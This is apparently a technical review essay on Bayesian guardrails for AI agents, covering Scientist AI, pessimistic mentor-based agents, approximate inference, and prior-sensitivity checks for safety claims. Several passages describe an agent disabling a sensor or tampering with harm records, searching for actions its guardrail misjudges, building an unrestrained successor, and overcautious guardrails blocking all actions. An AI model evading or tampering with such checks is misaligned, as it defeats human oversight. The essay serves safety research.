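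But describing a harmless action as "harmful when first tried" takes no more bits than describing a dangerous action of similar complexity that way. The guardrail would block familiar actions too. After a million harmless actions, a theory that the next one will cause harm needs about 20 bits to specify the number, plus some instructions. This theory fits the record perfectly and gives the next action a harm probability of 1. With this prior and this α, the guardrail would block every action, and no record of practical length would change that.

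Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that simple theories can fit a record of any size and still predict harm from harmless actions. Limiting this overcaution is the first open problem on their list. Full support makes this problem hard to solve, because a prior that rules nothing out keeps these theories in the set along with the true one. A designer could exclude theories with sudden exceptions or give them much less weight, but some real hazards are sudden exceptions.

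Non-Bayesian guardrails also face a trade-off between missed harms and false alarms. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite text and a computable filter that should block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. Such a filter exists only if an algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. If none can, a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem does not show how often such errors would occur in practice, and some policies can still be enforced exactly.

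### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the arms of a slot machine with unknown payoffs. The machine has ten arms, and the agent knows which of ten features each arm has but not which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1.

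If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set this threshold at the average reward they expect the best arm to have, so the arms with the highest payoffs are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible hidden lists, and each one is a theory. The simulation drew the true list uniformly at random, and the agent started with a uniform prior over all the lists. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards but chose partly at random. Four guardrails blocked any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a limit C. An episode also ended if a guardrail blocked every arm. The table summarises the results over 10,000 episodes.

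| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Probability under the true theory | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average | Posterior predictive probability | No deaths at small C; frequent deaths at larger C, with generally lower rewards than the cheating guardrail |
| Largest product | Probability under the theory with the largest posterior × harm | About as cautious as the α set with a low α |
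| α set | Highest probability in the set | α near 0: almost everything blocked, few deaths and low rewards; α near 1: little blocked and frequent deaths; α in between: similar to the average |

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at C = 0.1 because the limit applies to each action separately. An agent that took a 10 per cent risk 25 times would die in 93 per cent of episodes. Raising α made the agent less cautious and at first increased its rewards. At C = 0.1, however, rewards began to fall at high α because early deaths became more common.

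The average did about as well as the α set with a moderate α, so the experiment does not show that using the worst plausible theory is better overall. The advantage of the α set is that a designer can choose a low α to get fewer deaths, though with lower rewards.

The researchers also checked how often the α-set estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees this with 95 per cent probability only if α is below about 0.00005, and gives no guarantee if α is above about 0.001. For larger α, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true 50 per cent chance of exploding, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The overall rate would therefore be a misleading measure of safety, because it was good only due to the less dangerous arms.

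The simulation drew the truth from the agent's own prior, and every reward provided some evidence about the hidden list. The experiment therefore does not test how the guardrails perform with a wrong prior, such as one that omits the true theory or gives it a weight of one in a trillion, or when the record contains no evidence about the dangerous actions.

### Harm that occurred and harm that somebody recorded

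The method doesn't require a developer to write down a definition of harm, but it does need a process that produces data about harm. In the earlier example, the label "harm" means that harm occurred under one theory, and that harm was recorded under the other. The odds between the two theories stay at their prior value as long as the recording works. Suppose the first theory is true, but its prior odds against the second are 1 to 1,000.

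Suppose an agent proposes an action that would disable a sensor and then cause damage. "Occurred" predicts harm and "recorded" predicts none. If these are the only two theories, the average probability of harm is about one in 1,000. With a small enough α, both theories stay in the set and the guardrail blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues show that as α approaches zero, the probability that both theories stay in the set for as long as the recording works approaches 1.

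If the recording fails, the data no longer follow the true theory, so the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose harm occurs while the sensor is broken, and none is recorded. If "occurred", the true theory, gave that entry a probability of 10 per cent and "recorded" gave it 90 per cent, the odds of "occurred" against "recorded" fall ninefold. Ten such cases would reduce those odds by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

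The guardrail therefore has to prevent the first failure. Bengio and colleagues suggest it could do so if tampering with the record is itself a harm under the true theory. This would address deliberate tampering by the agent but not a sensor that breaks by accident.

### Learning from a mentor

The idea of acting on the worst plausible theory comes from earlier work on cautious agents. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that selects world models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

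Their safety proof covers any event that a program can recognise within the time and memory limits of the model class. It uses a modified version of the true model in which everything is the same until the event first happens, and the reward is zero forever after. Until then, the two models make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors stays the same. While the modified model is in the set, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or lets a mentor act, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time by its own choice is at most

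(1 − β) / (prior weight of the modified model)

The designer does not have to describe the event or even think of it, which helps with harms that nobody has foreseen. But the bound depends on the prior in the same way as the guardrail's bound does. If the true model takes 100 bits and the event another 20, a 95 per cent guarantee requires 1 − β to be below 4 × 10^−38.

The mentor reduces overcaution because, when it does something new and the rewards continue, this rules out the models that predicted disaster. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero, but they do not say how long either takes. Designers have to trust the mentor not to cause a catastrophe, though the mentor need not be able to recognise one. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor's demonstrations of harmless behaviour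 could also limit their guardrail's overcaution.

Cohen and colleagues used the α set for an agent that imitates a human demonstrator. The imitator picks each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to the demonstrator picking it. These probabilities add up to less than one when the models disagree, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

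In one example, the demonstrator sends restaurant preferences for three clients of a travel agency, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching that client's tastes. There were 3^12 (about 531,000) possible models of the demonstrator, and α was 10^−14. Over 32,768 steps, of which roughly 12,000 required a recommendation, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

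The theorem that limits these requests is far weaker than this result. It bounds the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking by

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

where w is the prior weight of the true model. If all the models in the restaurant example start with equal weight, this is about 2 × 10^50, while the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. Because α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and do not know whether a better bound is possible.

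One proposal is to start with a period in which the demonstrator makes every decision, and to use the posterior at the end of it as the new prior. If half of the remaining weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action at each step, the true model's weight doubles each time, and 100 steps could make up for the low prior weight of a model that takes 100 bits to describe. But if only one rival disagrees with the true model at each step, the true model's weight rises very slowly. For a rare harm, the rivals that matter may make the same predictions as the true model throughout the demonstration, in which case their odds relative to the true model are the same in the new prior as in the old one.

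### Pessimism through rewards

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) removes the true model's prior weight from the safety condition. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a large loss, −L. If an action has probability p of leading to −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. A mentor takes over when the agent's best expected value is −1 or lower. With L at one million, this happens if even the agent's best action has about a two-in-a-million chance of leading to the permanent loss.

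They prove that the agent's own choices will never be the first to trigger an event if

L ≥ 2^(K + c)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and c is a constant that does not depend on the event. The true model's prior weight, w, still affects how often the mentor has to take over for safety. The expected number of steps on which this happens is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

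where γ, a number below 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. Because of the logarithm, a true model of 200 bits only doubles this limit compared with one of 100 bits. In the imitation theorem, the same change would multiply the limit by at least 2^400.

The safety condition still depends on a description length, but now it is the catastrophe's. Each extra bit in that description doubles the required L and the limit on interventions. If the catastrophe takes 30 bits to describe, the true model takes 100 bits and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 7 trillion steps even if c is zero. The actual number of interventions could be much lower, as it was for the imitator.

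Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. If an achievement is beyond every mentor, the agent will not reach it. No algorithm can carry out the agent's calculations exactly, and the agent might build a successor that lacks its restraint.

### Returning to the average

In the July 2026 version of Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues use a different rule. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, rather than abstaining, would raise the log odds of harm by more than a set limit. It therefore does not block an answer merely because harm is likely either way. It estimates both odds from the posterior average, so a far-fetched theory counts only in proportion to its posterior weight.

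This avoids the problem of theories that forbid everything, but it restores the dependence on exact weights, and therefore on the description language. Bengio and colleagues also note that someone could engineer a prior so that the posterior steers decisions towards harm, and they require the prior and the data to be neutral.

### Problems that remain

A guardrail based on the α set would have to search for the most pessimistic plausible theory each time an agent proposed an action. Bengio and colleagues expect approximating the set to be much harder than approximating the posterior alone. They also need a way to turn safety rules written in ordinary language into events with probabilities, and a way to correct for errors in a learned estimate of harm, because the agent might learn to exploit those errors.

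A complete theory of the data would usually be too large to search for or calculate with. Bengio and his co-authors propose looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, similar to those people give when they cautiously consider what could go wrong before a risky decision. With such bounds, the prior might also no longer need to give positive weight to a single theory that is correct about everything. Nobody has yet proved such a bound, and all existing bounds assume an oracle that can supply the posterior. A co-author who posted Bengio's summary of the paper online expected readers to object that obtaining this oracle is the hard part, and agreed with that objection.

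## Computing the posterior approximately

An oracle would need the sum of prior times likelihood over all theories to supply the exact posterior. Nobody can calculate that sum when the theories are programs of unlimited length, because it has infinitely many terms and some programs never finish running. Even a small problem with finitely many theories can have too many to sum over. A causal model, for example, includes a graph whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. With five variables there are 29,281 possible graphs without loops, and with ten there are about 4.2 × 10^18.

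Individual predictions raise the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with wet grass in their 2025 paper on Scientist AI. It is easy to estimate the chance that the grass is wet if it is raining, but harder to estimate the chance that it is raining if the grass is wet, because that depends on every other possible cause, such as snow or a sprinkler that the question does not mention. If a question leaves 50 yes-or-no variables unstated, an exact answer may require summing over 2^50, or about 10^15, combinations.

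### Sampling, fitting and generating theories

The odds between two theories are much easier to calculate than either posterior, because the sum over all theories cancels out. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) uses these odds to move from theory to theory. At each step it proposes a small change to the current theory. It accepts the change if the new theory is more probable, and if the new theory is a tenth as probable, it accepts with probability one tenth. Over a long enough run, it visits each theory in proportion to its posterior.

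An MCMC run may need to be extremely long. If every route between two groups of good theories passes through a theory that is a billion times less probable, MCMC steps to that theory only about once in a billion attempts. Bengio and colleagues prefer other methods partly for this reason.

Variational methods approximate the posterior by fitting a distribution from a simpler family. They commonly minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(approximation, posterior), which barely penalises leaving out an improbable theory. Suppose an approximation omits one theory with a posterior probability of 0.01 but gives all the others the correct relative weights. The divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. The divergence in the other direction, KL(posterior, approximation), is infinite, but estimating it normally requires samples from the posterior, which the method is meant to produce.

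A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds a theory piece by piece, for example by adding arrows to a causal graph. Most generators learn from examples of the desired output. A GFlowNet learns from a score, in this case prior times likelihood, and training pushes it to produce each theory with a probability proportional to its score. If there is only one way to build each theory, a common version of the training error is

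[ln Z + ln q(H) − ln(P(H) × P(D | H))]²

where q(H) is the probability that the network produces theory H, and Z is a number that it learns at the same time. If the error is zero for every theory, q is the posterior and Z is the sum that nobody could calculate directly.

### Training once for many questions

Amortized inference means using a lot of compute to train a network once, so that it can then estimate many probabilities with little compute. In the 2025 design, the inference machine trains on simulations based on the world model's theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page. Perfect play is infeasible to compute, but a network trained on games generated from the rules became better than any human. An inference machine could similarly train on simulated emergencies that are rare in real data, as long as the world model's theories include them.

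In the July 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, a network called the Predictor estimates the probability of one statement given others. It can answer directly or with help from an Explainer, which proposes other statements that may bear on the question. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely the proposed statements are to be true, and the system averages over several sets of them. An exact calculation would average over all relevant statements, so the answer can be wrong if the Explainer never proposes the statement that describes a hazard.

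### How approximation can undo full support

Suppose a theory with a posterior of 0.01 gives an action a 50 per cent chance of causing harm, and all other theories give it no chance. The posterior predictive probability of harm is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.005

A sampler that misses this theory gives an estimate of zero. A guardrail with a limit of 1 in 1,000 would then allow an action that it would block if it used the exact posterior. The error is larger for a guardrail that acts on the worst plausible theory, because its estimate falls from 0.5 to zero.

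The prior still has full support, and the network may too, since many generators give every possible output some positive probability. But if the network gives the dangerous theory a probability of one in a billion and draws 1,000 theories for each question, it has only a one-in-a-million chance of drawing that theory on any given question. The guardrail then behaves almost as if the prior excluded the theory.

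If the theory has a posterior of 1 per cent, a perfect sampler taking a hundred independent draws would miss it 37 per cent of the time, and would need 299 draws for a 95 per cent chance of drawing it at least once. By the rule of three, with draws in place of trials, a theory with a posterior of one in a million needs about three million draws for the same chance. The perfect sampler's answers are still right on average over many repetitions, whereas a network that has not learned the theory gives nearly the same wrong answer every time.

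### Missing, spurious and misweighted theories

In his 2024 blog post on safety bounds, Bengio divides the errors of such a network into missing theories, spurious theories and inaccurate weights. A spurious theory is one the network treats as plausible even though the data count against it. Bengio is not very worried about these, because the correct theory stays under consideration and a false prediction of harm only makes the guardrail more cautious. Training can also remove spurious theories by generating theories from the network and checking them against the data.

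His reassurance applies to a guardrail that acts on the worst plausible theory. If the guardrail uses an average, as in the 2026 design, spurious theories that predict no harm can weaken a correct warning. In the example above, if these spurious theories had half the total weight, the estimate would fall from 0.005 to 0.0025.

When the network has the right theories but slightly wrong weights, more training can help. Developers can also measure the training errors and use them to put a confidence interval around each estimate. The guardrail can then act on the upper end of the interval.

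Bengio considers missing theories the serious danger, because they can make the system confidently wrong about harm. They are also hard to detect, since the network almost never generates a theory it considers extremely improbable. A test on the network's own samples can therefore be misleading, as the GFlowNet error shows. Suppose the network gives the dangerous theory a probability of one in a billion instead of the correct 0.01, gives all the others the correct relative weights, and learns a value of Z that is 1 per cent too low. The error is then practically zero for every theory the network normally generates. For the dangerous theory it is about 260, which would strongly push training to raise that theory's weight, but only if the theory came from a source other than the network's own samples.

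A confidence interval based on the same samples would be far too narrow. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that neural networks will always make mistakes, and that the system should therefore estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions it cannot answer reliably. This could work when its answers are visibly uncertain, but it does not help when a theory is missing and the remaining theories all agree that an action is safe.

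### Looking for missing theories

One remedy is to train the network on theories from a more exploratory generator. GFlowNets allow this because they can learn from any theory that has a score, however it was generated. Suppose a generator puts nearly all its probability on one theory, and gives a missing theory and each of a million worthless ones a probability of one in ten billion. An exploratory version could use the square roots of these probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. It would produce the missing theory about once in 1.1 million draws instead of once in ten billion, but about 91 per cent of its draws would be worthless.

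Exploring theories in this way takes computing time but doesn't require anyone to try a dangerous action. It can't guarantee success, though. Bengio and colleagues compare it to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher can measure the height of any spot and guess from the terrain where other peaks might be, but must visit every spot to be certain of finding them all.

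Another remedy is to have the system score every published theory, as Bengio proposed for the prior, so that it could miss only theories that humans have also missed. But published theories usually describe one part of the world, and a hazard may arise from a combination of parts. A library of 100 million theories contains about 5 × 10^15 pairs, too many to check one by one.

Bengio also points out that if an AI uses the same posterior to choose actions and to reject harmful ones, a theory missing from the posterior is missing for both purposes, so the AI could not deliberately use a hazard that it did not represent. It could still cause the harm by accident, and the argument does not cover a guardrail around someone else's agent, because that agent may have learned the missing theory.

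At run time, the system could search specifically for a plausible theory under which the proposed action causes harm. In the example, only one theory predicts harm, so assuming that harm will occur raises its posterior from 0.01 to 1. A generator that samples correctly under this assumption would find the theory on its first draw, instead of needing hundreds. But if the same network has to learn these conditional probabilities, it may miss the theory again.

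If a search finds no theory whose posterior times harm reaches the threshold, how reassuring that is depends on how good the search method is. A proof that no such theory exists would be stronger. Bengio credits his collaborator David Dalrymple with proposing branch and bound as a way to produce one. This method divides the theories into groups and calculates an upper limit on posterior times harm for the theories in each group. It discards groups whose limit is below the threshold and splits the others further. If no groups remain, every theory has been shown to be below the threshold without being examined individually.

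A capable agent makes these errors more dangerous because it may search for them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find actions on which the guardrail gives the wrong answer, much as users find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. If an agent tries 100,000 harmful variations, about ten would be expected to pass, so the guardrail's average error rate is a poor measure of its safety against that agent.

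### What more computation can achieve

Language models learn from human text, so the amount of text limits their accuracy. Bengio and colleagues argue that an inference machine has no such limit, because it can generate as much practice data as its computing power allows. The ideal training objective has a single best solution, the exact posterior, and they expect larger networks trained for longer to approach it.

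But they would approach the posterior that follows from the chosen prior and the available data. In the earlier icy-road example, two assessors put the chance of a crash on the first icy trip at 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20 because they had different priors, and unlimited computing power would not change either figure.

More computation can move an estimate away from the truth. Suppose the vehicle actually crashes on half its icy trips, and a partly trained network with the first assessor's prior happens to give the dangerous theory a weight of 10 per cent. Further training would lower this to the correct posterior value of 0.1 per cent, and the estimated chance of a crash would fall from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the Predictor's aim as modelling the world as it actually is. Besides computation, that requires a suitable prior and data that distinguish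 the theories.

The 2026 paper states that the Predictor approaches its target with more computation, not more data. It also separates uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about the calculation. The prior and the data together determine mathematically whether the posterior probability of harm is below 1 in 1,000, but a system's answer may still be uncertain because it has not computed for long enough.

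Bengio and colleagues also assume in that paper that the network converges to the posterior, meaning that its error shrinks towards zero on all but a vanishing share of the questions that arise in use. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, it may still be overconfident on rare questions. If an agent proposes a million harmless actions and one catastrophic one, a network that is wrong only about the catastrophic one has an error rate of about one in a million.

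The definition of overconfidence also includes a tolerance. At a tolerance of 1 per cent, an answer is overconfident about safety if the network's estimate of the probability of harm is below 0.5 per cent while the posterior probability is above 1 per cent. An estimate of zero when the posterior probability is 0.5 per cent would not count. A stricter tolerance would include this error, but the paper does not specify how much training it would take to meet one.

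### The network's preferences as a second prior

In the 2025 design, the preference mentioned earlier for theories that take little computation to use comes from approximating the posterior, not from the stated prior. The inference machine may have to estimate each theory's likelihood, and a poor approximation tends to underestimate that likelihood when the theory's predictions are hard to calculate. Under a description-length prior, an estimate 1,000 times too low has about the same effect as adding ten bits to the theory's description. A developer could publish the full prior without revealing this penalty.

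The network's structure and starting weights also affect its answers. Two networks that fit the same training questions equally well can give different answers about a new hazard because they generalize differently. A Predictor that started from an existing language model would inherit habits the model learned by imitating people. Bengio and colleagues therefore specify that the Predictor should not start from one, although they suggest that experiments with such a model could provide useful evidence.

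Their 2026 safety theorem depends on this starting distribution, which they distinguish from the Bayesian prior. They group possible networks by training error. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and C limits how many times training can multiply that share within a group. The theorem states that

probability that training produces a dangerous network ≤ C × R

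A network counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log odds of a specified harm under the exact posterior by more than a set limit. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1 per cent of networks make each error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

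This number is meant as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a single missing theory could cause all 10,000 errors, which would then be coordinated without any hidden goal. If 1 per cent of the networks in a group lack the theory that explains how the conversations harm users, about 1 per cent of that group could be dangerous.

Neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. The paper suggests training many networks from random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training errors. Finding many dangerous networks would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, says the safety case rests on assumptions and does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes.

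### The scale of experiments so far

The 2025 Scientist AI paper cites work by Deleu and colleagues from 2022 and 2023, in which GFlowNets generated causal models approximately in proportion to their posterior probability. The paper cautions that researchers had tried these methods only on theories about particular domains, with descriptions short enough to be handled by networks much smaller than the leading AI systems. The methods had not yet been shown to work at a larger scale.

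The exploding-bandit experiment described earlier, from Bengio and colleagues' paper on Bayesian oracles, had only 1,024 theories. A computer can update the probability of each one individually, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a network has to find the plausible theories itself.

The July 2026 paper develops the theory of the Predictor but does not report training one. It states requirements for the training objective and for converting raw text into suitable data, but gives no complete algorithm for converting the text. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach can reuse the tools behind today's most advanced AI systems and would not take a decade.

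Larger experiments will also be harder to check. With five variables, researchers can list all 29,281 causal graphs, calculate the exact posterior and see whether a generator has missed any of them. Listing every graph is already impractical with ten variables, and theories about the real world would involve far more.

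## Testing and reporting how much a safety claim owes to its prior

Readers of a safety report cannot tell from a posterior probability alone whether it came mainly from the evidence or the prior. The assessor can find out with a few extra calculations and publish them with the claim.

### Stating the claim

A safety claim should name the harm, the limit on its probability and the exposure (the amount of use the limit covers). Betschinske and colleagues describe how engineers reach such a claim under ISO 21448. For each hazardous behaviour, the engineers choose a benchmark, derive an acceptable rate from it and turn that rate into a test with a pass mark. For unwanted emergency braking, the benchmark is the average distance people drive between rear-end collisions. This benchmark is cautious because unwanted braking does not always cause a collision, but lenient because it ignores the collisions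 that the system fails to prevent.

Suppose the assessor of the earlier system, which has run 1,000 trials without failure, claims that the chance of at least one failure in the next million trials is below 1 per cent. The assessor's prior gives a 9 per cent probability to "cannot fail" and spreads the rest uniformly over all failure rates. The report should state this prior, the reasons for it and the date the assessor wrote it down, which should be before the first trial.

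### The claim before and after the data

The assessor next repeats the calculation without any data, to see what the prior alone implies about harm in use. Comparing the odds of a million trials without a failure before and after testing shows how much the evidence changed them. The table makes this comparison for the assessor's prior and for Beta(0.0114, 1), the prior given earlier for someone 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

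| Prior | No failure in a million trials, before testing | After 1,000 clean trials | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.0114, 1) | 85% | 92% | 2.2 |
| 9% on "cannot fail", the rest uniform | 9% | 99% | about 1,000 |

Under the beta curve, the final 92 per cent comes mostly from the 85 per cent that the assessor assumed at the start. The factor of 1,000 also depends on the prior, even though the assessor who started at 9 per cent seems to have learned much more. A uniform spread makes faulty systems easy to detect because it includes hardly any that fail only once in 100,000 trials.

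### Raising the prior to a power

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose a check that does not require the assessor to think of a second prior. The assessor raises the prior density to a power α close to 1, rescales it and recalculates the posterior. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. A beta prior stays in the same family:

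Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1)

After 1,000 clean trials, the Jeffreys prior gives a failure probability of 1 in 2,002 for the next trial. Raising the prior to a power α of 0.9 changes this to 1 in 1,820, and an α of 1.1 changes it to 1 in 2,220. The estimate from a Beta(0.0114, 1) prior is far more sensitive to α. It is 1 in 88,000 with the prior unchanged (α = 1), but 1 in 47,000 at 0.99 and about 1 in 650,000 at 1.01. At 1.012 the area under the posterior curve is infinite, so the calculation gives no estimate.

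The assessor also raises the likelihood to a power, which is like changing the amount of data, as in Miller and Dunson's method. If the posterior responds to both changes, the prior and the data may conflict. If it responds to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, the data are weak. Kallioinen and colleagues expect the second pattern when, for example, a researcher believes an event occurs about once in 1,000 cases and has not seen it in 100 observations. Their software measures how far the posterior moves on a scale from 0 to 1, and they treat a rate of 0.05 per doubling of α as a sign of sensitivity.

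The check is good at finding accidental assumptions. In one example, a model predicted body fat from 13 characteristics and used the same prior for every coefficient, which looked harmless. The check flagged the coefficient for wrist circumference. Wrists vary much less than abdomens, so the shared prior had pulled this coefficient too close to zero. Adjusting the prior for the scale of each measurement moved the estimate from −1.45 to −1.86.

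Power-scaling can miss kinds of prior dependence that matter for rare harms. A uniform prior raised to any power is still uniform, so the check detects no sensitivity, even though switching to the Jeffreys prior would halve the estimate. A hypothesis with zero prior probability also stays at zero. To save time, the software reweights samples from the original posterior, so it cannot recover a hypothesis that the sampler missed. Kallioinen and colleagues caution against repeatedly adjusting a prior until the warnings disappear.

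### The tipping point

A tipping-point analysis starts from the decision and asks how much the prior would have to change to reverse it. Let w be the prior probability that the system cannot fail, with the rest spread uniformly. After 1,000 clean trials, a system that can fail has a 0.999 chance of failing at least once in the next million. The overall chance is therefore

0.999 × [(1 − w)/1,001] / [w + (1 − w)/1,001]

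Setting this equal to 0.01 and rearranging gives

(1 − w)/w = 1,001 × 0.01 / (0.999 − 0.01) ≈ 10.12

so w is 1/11.12, or about 9 per cent. With w at 8 per cent the chance of a failure is 1.1 per cent and the claim fails. With w at zero, the chance is 99.9 per cent. The assessor's prior is almost exactly at the tipping point, so small changes reverse the decision. Raising the two weights to the power 1.1 and rescaling them lowers w to 7.3 per cent and raises the chance of a failure to 1.3 per cent.

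An assessor might include a modest-sounding 9 per cent belief merely to avoid ruling anything out. The system would then pass just because the assessor followed the advice to give every hypothesis some weight.

The result depends just as much on how the assessor spreads the remaining probability:

| Failure rates if the system can fail | Belief in "cannot fail" needed for the claim | Factor by which the record favours "cannot fail" |
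|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 9% | 1,001 |
| Uniform over log p, down to one in a billion | 97% | 1.6 |
| Exactly 1 in 10,000 | 98.9% | 1.1 |
| Least favourable, about 7 in a million | 98.99% | 1.007 |

Without any testing, a belief of 99 per cent would be enough under all these assumptions. With the least favourable failure rate, 1,000 clean trials therefore lower the required belief by only 0.01 percentage points.

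A reviewer should first ask for evidence that the failure rate is zero or close to it, because a merely low rate is not enough. If the 9 per cent is assigned to a failure rate of one in ten million instead of zero, the chance of a failure in the next million trials is about 10 per cent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* lists kinds of evidence that assessors use to support such beliefs, including successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of reused code and the quality of the development process. Experience with similar systems is the easiest to turn into a number. If 20 comparable systems have each completed many millions of trials, at least five must have had no failures for the reviewer to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that more than 9 per cent of such systems are failure-free. The reviewer must then judge whether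 the new system is similar enough to those 20.

The reviewer should also check that the assessor has not used the same evidence twice. If the prior gives a 1 per cent probability that the system cannot fail and is otherwise uniform over failure rates, nine clean trials raise that probability to 9 per cent. An assessor who then used 9 per cent as the prior and counted all 1,000 clean trials, including those nine, would report a 1 per cent chance that the system can fail, when the correct figure is 9 per cent.

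### Limits that need no prior

An exact binomial interval contains the failure rates that are compatible with the test record at a chosen confidence level. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that corresponds to ten harmful outputs in 10,000. The 95 per cent interval runs from 4.8 to 18 per 10,000, although the paper misprints the upper limit as a tenth of this value. For 1,000 trials without a failure, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is about 0.3 per cent, by the rule of three.

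That limit is far too high to support the assessor's claim. A 99 per cent chance of surviving a million trials requires a failure rate of about one in 100 million. Showing that the rate is this low at 95 per cent confidence, without a prior, takes about 300 million clean trials, and the assessor has 1,000. Publishing the required and actual numbers of trials side by side is perhaps the simplest way to show how much the claim depends on its prior.

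Exact intervals are valid only if the tester fixes the number of trials in advance. Suppose a tester wants to show that a failure rate is below 0.3 per cent and plans about 1,000 trials with no failures. After one failure the tester extends the test to 1,580 trials, and after a second to 2,100, because the exact limit would still be low enough if no more failures occurred. A system whose true rate is exactly 0.3 per cent will then pass about 9 per cent of the time instead of 5, and it would eventually pass if the tester kept extending the test indefinitely.

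A confidence sequence removes this problem. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines it as a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true value with a stated probability. The tester can therefore look after every trial and stop at any time. For a clean record of n trials, one such sequence keeps every failure rate p for which

[1/(n + 1)] / (1 − p)^n < 20

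The numerator is the probability of the record averaged over a uniform spread of failure rates, and the denominator is its probability if the rate is p. When p is the true rate, this ratio starts at 1 and its expected next value always equals its present one. By Ville's result, used earlier for the harm bounds, the ratio then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. After 1,000 clean trials the upper limit is 0.99 per cent, about three times the exact limit, because it has to remain valid no matter when testing stops.

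The uniform spread in this formula acts like a prior, but choosing a poor one only widens the intervals. If the tester instead puts half the weight on "cannot fail" and spreads the rest uniformly, the limit after 1,000 clean trials falls to 0.37 per cent. If a failure occurs, the intervals are slightly wider than under the uniform spread, and the 95 per cent guarantee still holds. In a Bayesian claim, putting the same weight on "cannot fail" could make the reported probability badly wrong.

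Confidence sequences also work for samples from a finite collection, such as a month of stored conversations. In an example from *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020), an urn holds 650 green and 350 red balls, and 61 draws are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that most are green. The approximate versions in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) need weaker assumptions but are a poor choice for rare harms, because they estimate the variation from the data, and a record with no failures shows no variation.

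### When the prior carries the claim

A reviewer should suspect that a claim depends mostly on its prior if the test results barely changed the odds, if another defensible prior would reverse the decision, or if the claim covers far more use than the tests did. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) recalls a 1990s debate about civil aviation, where the required reliability was far higher than affordable testing could show. Participants concluded that confidence in such claims has to come partly from sources other than safe operation. A claim that depends on its prior can therefore still be reasonable if good evidence supports the prior.

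An inspection can provide some of that evidence. Suppose it would find a fault in 90 per cent of faulty systems. If it finds none in this system, the odds that the system cannot fail rise tenfold, which would raise a belief of 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. But inspectors may be worst at finding the faults that cause rare failures, so the 90 per cent should apply to those faults. Tests that create dangerous conditions can also distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones much faster than routine trials, as in Kaur's example of attacks on a language model.

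The assessor can also limit the claim to fewer future trials. With a uniform prior that gives no weight to the system being unable to fail, 1,000 clean trials support a chance of failure below 1 per cent over the next ten trials. Such a claim is of little use by itself, but it suggests releasing the system in stages, with each period of safe operation helping to justify a longer one.

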